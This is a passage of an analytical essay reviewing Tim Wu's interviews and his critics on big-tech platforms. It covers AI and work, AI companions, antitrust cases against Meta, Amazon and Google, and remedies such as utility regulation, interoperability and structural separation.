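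Wu said the internet was supposed to extend what people could do, while AI is supposed to do it for them. He said a good tool makes up for a human weakness, as a frying pan does for a cook, but AI is very good at writing, and Wu is a writer who likes writing. He imagined everyone becoming "middle management", supervising machines that "get to do the good stuff". In CIGI's transcript, he connected this with convenience, saying that when people are asked what they deliberately do the hard way, they usually name a hobby that gives their lives meaning, such as cooking from scratch or climbing a mountain.

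This explains why people might resent AI even if it made them richer, but replacing someone's work is hard to distinguish from augmenting it. A program that drafts letters replaces the work of someone who enjoys drafting and helps someone who would rather be with clients. Many people would gladly let AI search for a lost email, one of Wu's examples of tedious office work.

Wu extended the distinction to economics in the second part of his Intelligence Squared interview, released on 2 January 2026. According to an automated summary, he said AI could turn out like the plow, which made individual farmers more productive, or like the cotton gin, which strengthened plantation slavery for decades. He wanted regulators to push it towards the plow. The cotton gin also made workers more productive, but it cleaned cotton so quickly that planters wanted more enslaved people to grow it, and the planters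 kept the gains. Augmenting work may do little for workers if somebody else owns the tool and sets the terms.

Wu worries about AI companions because affection could hold users more firmly than convenience does. He told Cox that there is "something dark" about designing an AI friend or lover to extract money or data. He called the practice unethical and manipulative, though less overt than a scam. He thought the country might eventually need laws against emotional manipulation by AI, but he described the area as "uncharted legal territory" and did not say what they would forbid. Such laws would have to distinguish manipulation from the comfort that lonely people find in these products, and a company can sell both in the same app.

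Bednar pointed to AI systems trained on Wikipedia and to new LinkedIn terms that let the company train AI on its members' information. She asked whether this was a form of tying, which in antitrust law means making customers take one product to get another. Wu did not answer the legal question. He said that in these business models "the extraction is of us", and blamed the failure to pass privacy laws. He said people had given up their data with less protest than there was when silver and gold were taken from the Americas, where "at least those guys put up a fight".

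Privacy law might help LinkedIn's members, who could opt out but had to find the setting first. It would do little for Wikipedia, whose volunteers publish their work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Copying an article leaves the original in place, unlike taking silver. But Wikipedia could be harmed because people who get its information from a chatbot may stop visiting, and so stop editing and donating.

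### Catastrophic risk and alignment

In the TechTank, *Capitalisn't*, Toronto and Cox interviews, nobody asked Wu about catastrophic risk from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he did not discuss either. He did tell Bednar that he was worried about "the future of civilization", but he was talking about the decline of liberal democracy. His silence on the AI risks is not evidence that he thinks they are small or large.

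## The remedies he proposed and how hosts challenged them

Wu wants to stop the platforms from blocking their challengers, and increasingly he also wants to limit what they take. The two aims can conflict, because a regulated monopolist may be harder to replace than an unregulated one. In CIGI's transcript of the Toronto event, he compares good government to a gardener who doesn't let mint take over the garden. He prefers this to the libertarian "night watchman" state, which stays out of most things. Of all his interviewers, Luigi Zingales questioned him most closely about which tools the government should use.

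### Antitrust suits and merger control

Wu fully supported antitrust enforcement, the only remedy he proposed that needs no new law. In Chicago Booth Review's transcript of *Capitalisn't*, he called the Biden administration's antitrust campaign a "long game". He said antitrust had been "on the verge of its own extinction", a parlor game that produced very little, but was now back in use.

The results in court have been mixed. Wu told Turner Lee that there had been "an entire trial of Facebook in February", and guessed that perhaps 1 percent of Americans knew their government was trying to break the company up. The trial actually ran from April to May 2025. Facebook's owner, Meta, had already won by the time Brookings released the episode on 24 November. Six days earlier, Judge James Boasberg had ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta currently held a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January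 2026.

The case depended on which companies count as Meta's competitors. The FTC said Meta dominated the market for keeping up with friends and family, a market that excluded TikTok and YouTube. Meta relied on an experiment by the economist John List, who paid people to stay off Facebook and found that several of them went to those two services. Zingales discussed the ruling with Bethany McLean in a segment recorded without Wu. He pointed out that more than half of the people in the experiment had not gone to any other social media, and took this as a sign that Facebook has no close substitute. But Meta also loses business when users go offline, so if many would do so because Facebook got slightly worse, that threat limits Meta's power even without a similar rival.

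Zingales drew a more convincing lesson from the Meta case. He thought it showed that the government can't act later against a merger it wrongly allowed, at least within a reasonable time. The FTC had let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and challenged the purchases only years later. Economists often say that wrongly blocking a merger is worse than wrongly allowing one, because they assume the government can always act later.

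The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon has not yet tested Wu's approach because the judge set the trial for February 2027. The Justice Department won its Google advertising case in April 2025 but did not get the breakup it wanted.

### Platform neutrality

Wu told Turner Lee that his new book was the one most closely related to his work on net neutrality. Platform neutrality would require a platform to treat all its sellers or users alike. Amazon "should not be picking and choosing between sellers", he said, and certainly should not put them in "tournaments", meaning the auctions for sponsored results. He added that such rules have to be written carefully.

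Neutrality rules for platforms would be harder to write than the original ones for internet providers. A provider can carry every website's traffic on equal terms, but a search page has only one top place, and somebody has to decide who gets it. A neutrality rule could ban paid placement, or make Amazon rank its own products by the same criteria as everyone else's. Wu did not say which he had in mind. Neutrality also doesn't limit how much a platform charges, since Amazon could take half of every seller's revenue and still treat them all alike.

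The model, net neutrality, now survives only in state laws such as California's, because a federal appeals court struck down the national rules in January 2025. *Why the economy has that ‘weird feeling of something you like getting worse’* (Lichtenberg, 2025), an interview with Wu for Fortune, nevertheless calls net neutrality a clear victory that is "still on the books".

### Limits on the take and utility regulation

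Zingales asked Wu why he didn't simply apply public utility law to the platforms. Wu mentions the idea at the end of his book, but Zingales thought he didn't seem keen on it.

Wu answered that he had become "increasingly converted". He thought the technologies were now mature enough, and their take big enough, to justify the traditional rules for utilities and common carriers (businesses such as railroads that must serve everyone on fair terms). If railroads or toll bridges were collecting a private tax on the whole economy, he said, the government would limit or abolish it. He suggested telling Amazon "you get 30%, no more", and added that "maybe that would be a good thing".

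He hesitated for two reasons. The first was "some nervousness about price regulation", which he blamed on growing up in the 1980s and 1990s and listening to a lot of microeconomists. The second was that a regulator who accepts a monopoly may make it impossible to challenge. He said hardly anyone can challenge an electric utility today, because utilities are "almost part of government". He described an "internal war" between wanting to limit extraction and fearing that regulation would protect the company doing it.

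The 30 percent cap shows why price regulation made him nervous. Amazon could take at most $3 from the sale of a $10 phone case. If storing and delivering the case cost $4, Amazon would lose money on every sale and would probably stop handling cheap goods. If the cap left out delivery, Amazon could raise its delivery charges instead. A regulator would have to work out a fair price for each service and update it as the services changed. Wu also raised the idea of tying Amazon's fees to those of other platforms, but admitted to Turner Lee, "I don't know what we do."

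Congress would probably have to act first. Wu told McLean that no existing utility statute applies to whatever new industry emerges. He thought the closest thing was the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms, but called it a "very partial approach".

### The electricity comparison

Wu was much less hesitant in rejecting the claim that platforms need their profits to fund future inventions. He said in Toronto that nobody let the companies that electrified Ontario charge what they liked on the grounds that "they have to invent the computer or something like that". He argued that the public has been "blackmailed by the innovation promise" into believing that only today's platforms can innovate. On *Capitalisn't* he said the platforms have "main character syndrome", a teenage expression for behaving as if everyone else's story were about them.

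He gave Turner Lee a fuller version, in which electric companies wired every house, then kept raising their prices and announced that only their own refrigerators would work. He said the public would not have put up with it. His example combines complaints about price and discrimination, and utility regulation deals with both.

Wu could have strengthened his case by citing AT&T. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947 while regulators controlled the company's telephone rates, so price limits don't have to stop invention. But AT&T was also a secure monopoly, and the platforms' defenders say the steady revenue of such a monopoly pays for ambitious research. The comparison with electricity is weaker on this point, because households wanted much the same service from their electric company every year, while platforms still compete partly by adding new services.

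### Interoperability

Zingales shared Wu's fear that regulation would entrench the platforms, and proposed interoperability as a solution. The first telephone customers could call only people on their own company's network, so the biggest network was the most valuable to join. Today a Verizon customer can call an AT&T customer. Zingales wanted to require the same interoperability of Facebook, X and "everybody".

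A person with 200 friends on Facebook would lose touch with 195 of them by moving to a rival that only five have joined. If the two services had to exchange messages, she would lose none, and the rival could win her over with better privacy or fewer ads. Zingales liked that no regulator would have to set a price. *Equitable Interoperability*, a law review article, likewise argues that interoperability is less intrusive than many other forms of regulation and well suited to fast-changing digital technology.

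Wu joked that economists are drawn to interoperability "like moths toward a light", and Zingales admitted that he was. Wu was "not unsympathetic", but his time in government had made him cautious. He thought interoperability worked best where a system has a natural break, and said, "I guess it's a matter of engineering as much as anything." Regulators could make the Bell company connect its local lines to every long-distance company because local and long-distance service were already distinct. It would be harder to make Amazon's marketplace work with any outside delivery company, and Amazon would have a strong incentive to make the connection work badly.

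Wu and Zingales were both partly right. Messages between friends look like a natural point of separation, so Zingales's proposal suits Facebook fairly well. It suits Amazon, Wu's main example, much less well.

### Structural separation

Zingales replied that the problem was "engineering plus incentive". While on the board of an Italian telecom company, he had seen how badly it opened its network to competitors, because a company that owns the main network has an incentive to hold back its rivals. He proposed giving the network to a separate owner. This is a form of structural separation, which means barring a company from owning two linked businesses or splitting it if it already does.

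If Amazon makes $4 when a shopper buys its own brand of batteries and $2 when she buys another seller's, it gains $2 by steering her to its own. A marketplace that sold no batteries of its own would make $2 whichever seller she chose, so it would have no reason to steer her. Zingales therefore thought separation was largely self-enforcing. Wu called himself "a huge believer" in separation.

Zingales then asked why judges, regulators and legislators were so afraid to use it. "Because they're cowards," Wu said, adding that they had become more so over time. He said that for most of AT&T's history, the government let it keep the telephone monopoly but forced it out of each new industry it entered, including broadcasting, film, computing and semiconductors.

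Wu simplified this history. The policy he describes was real, but the government often achieved its aims through bargaining and licensing as well as expulsion. AT&T left broadcasting in 1926 by selling its main station to the Radio Corporation of America, as part of a private settlement with its partners in the radio business. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the commercial computer business, but the company went on making semiconductors for its own telephone system. The same settlement made AT&T license its patents, including those on the transistor, which helped other companies build the semiconductor industry.

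Wu soon shifted his explanation from cowardice to conformity. He said people in Washington make an idea taboo by treating anyone who supports it as crazy or communist, without explaining why. He compared this with General Motors in the 1960s, where people who liked small cars were dismissed as "pinkos" and hippies. He admitted that he had no good answer to Zingales's question. One answer is that judges have a legal reason for caution, because in 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to break up Microsoft and asked for clearer evidence that the company's illegal conduct had caused its monopoly.

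The two men readily agreed on separation, and neither mentioned its limits. A marketplace that sold no products of its own would still have all the buyers, and it could still auction its top search results. Separation would stop Amazon from favoring its own goods, but it would not by itself reduce the fees that Wu complains about most.

### Collective bargaining

Wu also wants to strengthen the people who have to deal with the platforms. He told Turner Lee that news organizations should be able to band together and bargain over the sale of their work, though he acknowledged that some people think this is "a terrible idea". He called the principle countervailing power, the strength that weaker parties gain by acting together. The principle follows from his remark that in business the few beat the many "if they're concentrated enough".

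In the United States, publishers that agree among themselves on a price risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need an exemption from Congress. They would also need something the platform can't easily do without. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Amazon's sellers would have even less leverage, because there are so many of them and most are easy to replace.

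In an interview with Fortune, Wu cited the National Football League as a model. The league limits each team's spending on players and gives the worst teams the first choice of new ones, so a small city like Kansas City can beat New York. Wu called this "aggressive rebalancing". The example is odd for an antitrust lawyer, since the team owners are agreeing not to compete freely for players. The arrangement is legal largely because the players' union bargains over it, so it may be a better argument for countervailing power than for competition.

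### Public options

Wu did not propose a public option for AI or any other platform in his interviews with *Capitalisn't*, TechTank, Bednar, Cox or Fortune, though his praise for public marketplaces and Wikipedia might suggest that he wants one. A public option is a service run or funded by the public that competes with private ones.

Wu's remarks concern three different arrangements: public ownership, public funding and private nonprofits. A city that runs its own market is an example of public ownership. Public funding would mean using taxes to pay for a service that someone else might run. Wikipedia is a private nonprofit, with neither public ownership nor public funding. When Wu regretted that his idealistic friends had not built nonprofit versions of Google or Facebook, he meant that they should have done so themselves, without the state.

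He was wary of state ownership when Lichtenberg brought up socialism. "I'm not a socialist," he said, and he compared the Trump administration's purchase of stakes in companies such as Intel to a command economy. That objection doesn't rule out a public option, because owning part of a private company is different from offering the public an alternative to it. On *Capitalisn't*, he called for a revival of movements that believed in private property and "decentralized capitalism", including the British distributists, who wanted property spread widely among families. When Cox asked about a digital-age New Deal, he said it "could help rebalance things" but did not say what it would contain.

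### The 2024 election

Zingales liked what Lina Khan had done but thought the Biden administration had gone about its antitrust campaign in the wrong way. He thought the Democrats were too divided to take on such powerful companies, and could not even pass a law. He called the campaign "a guerrilla tactic against the strongest army in the world". He also thought a friend could be right that Khan had won Trump the election by driving Silicon Valley to his side.

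Wu pointed to inflation and immigration, and doubted that many voters were thinking about Khan. He conceded that Elon Musk might not have turned against the party, but said both sides had so much money that another billion dollars would have made no difference. Zingales answered that the Democrats had money only because their candidate, Kamala Harris, refused to run on Khan's policies. Wu said he "conclusively" rejected the theory, and thought Harris might have done better with a tougher line on price gouging.

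Neither offered evidence that could settle the matter. Wu's point about money is plausible for advertising in a presidential race, but Musk also owned a social network. The point also fits awkwardly with his book's argument that economic power becomes political power. Wu partly resolved this by saying that money matters more in obscure local races. He also told Fortune that big technology companies had so much influence over Congress that it was "impossible to get a vote on anything" while he was in the White House.

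Wu came closer to Zingales's view when he imagined a president who controlled Congress and told the companies to break themselves up or be broken up. "Lina and I needed more power," he said, half-joking. He also thought the administration had done too little that ordinary people could notice.

Wu told Turner Lee he was pleased that the Trump administration had kept the lawsuits going, but feared it might use them as a "cudgel" to make the companies help Trump politically. He said he would be less alarmed if the companies paid a couple of million dollars than if they helped with something unconstitutional. He was more hopeful on *Capitalisn't*, where he said that Mark Zuckerberg had gone to the president to try to settle the Facebook case and had failed, and that dropping all the cases would cause a public outcry.

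Eby (2026) reported in *Is Antitrust Enough?*, a May review for The Nation, that the administration had so far continued every major case. This eases the worry about a quiet settlement but does less to answer Wu's main fear, because a president can use a lawsuit to threaten a company only while the case is pending.

### Critics on both sides

Eby accepts much of Wu's diagnosis but thinks antitrust comes too late to help sellers who have already gone bankrupt and does nothing about the investors who demanded rapid growth from the start. Wu says the platforms began to get worse around 2013. Eby asks why he doesn't go back to 1999, when Google took its first money from venture capitalists who expected a large return.

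Eby also doubts that opening up the platforms would reduce extraction. He argues that when Google has to share search data with competitors, more companies can exploit the same data. That could happen if users can't see how each company treats them, but if they can, rivals might compete by taking less from them, as Wu hopes. Eby also notes that when the EU made Google offer Android users a choice of search engines, the highest bidders got the places and squeezed out smaller companies such as DuckDuckGo. This example is weaker because Google dropped the auction in 2021 and let eligible rivals appear for free. The episode fits Wu's warning to Zingales that such remedies fail unless they are well designed.

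Eby's most original objection is that Washington benefits from concentration. The government can enforce sanctions or collect intelligence more easily through a few large American companies than through hundreds of small ones, so it may not want to weaken them. Eby would combine antitrust with public ownership of digital infrastructure, which he says is far outside Wu's vision.

Cory Doctorow, the writer who coined "enshittification" for the way platforms get worse, is closer to Eby on this point. Wu agreed with Fortune that his argument has a lot in common with that of Doctorow, an old friend, and the two appeared together on The Ezra Klein Show in February 2026. Their differences are clearer in Doctorow's other interviews. The Jim Rutt Show's notes describe his vision, more sweeping than anything Wu has proposed, of replacing the American platforms with "digital public goods" that would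 be run internationally but controlled locally.

Doctorow is also keener on interoperability than Wu. In his own *Capitalisn't* episode, summarized by ECGI, he blamed intellectual property law for preventing it, especially the rules against bypassing digital locks. If Congress relaxed those rules, a rival could connect to a platform without the platform's help. This would partly answer Wu's worry about sabotage, though the platform could still change its systems repeatedly to break the connection.

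Morris (2026), in *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet*, criticizes Wu, Doctorow and Klein from the opposite direction. He argues that entrepreneurs made online trade safe with inventions such as eBay's seller ratings, and that many defenses against spam and bots depend on collecting data about users. He asks the critics what better internet they think somebody blocked. His examples show that some data collection is useful, but not that platforms collect only as much as they would under competition. They also raise a practical difficulty for Zingales's proposal, because a network that must accept messages from every rival also has to keep out spammers who use those rivals.
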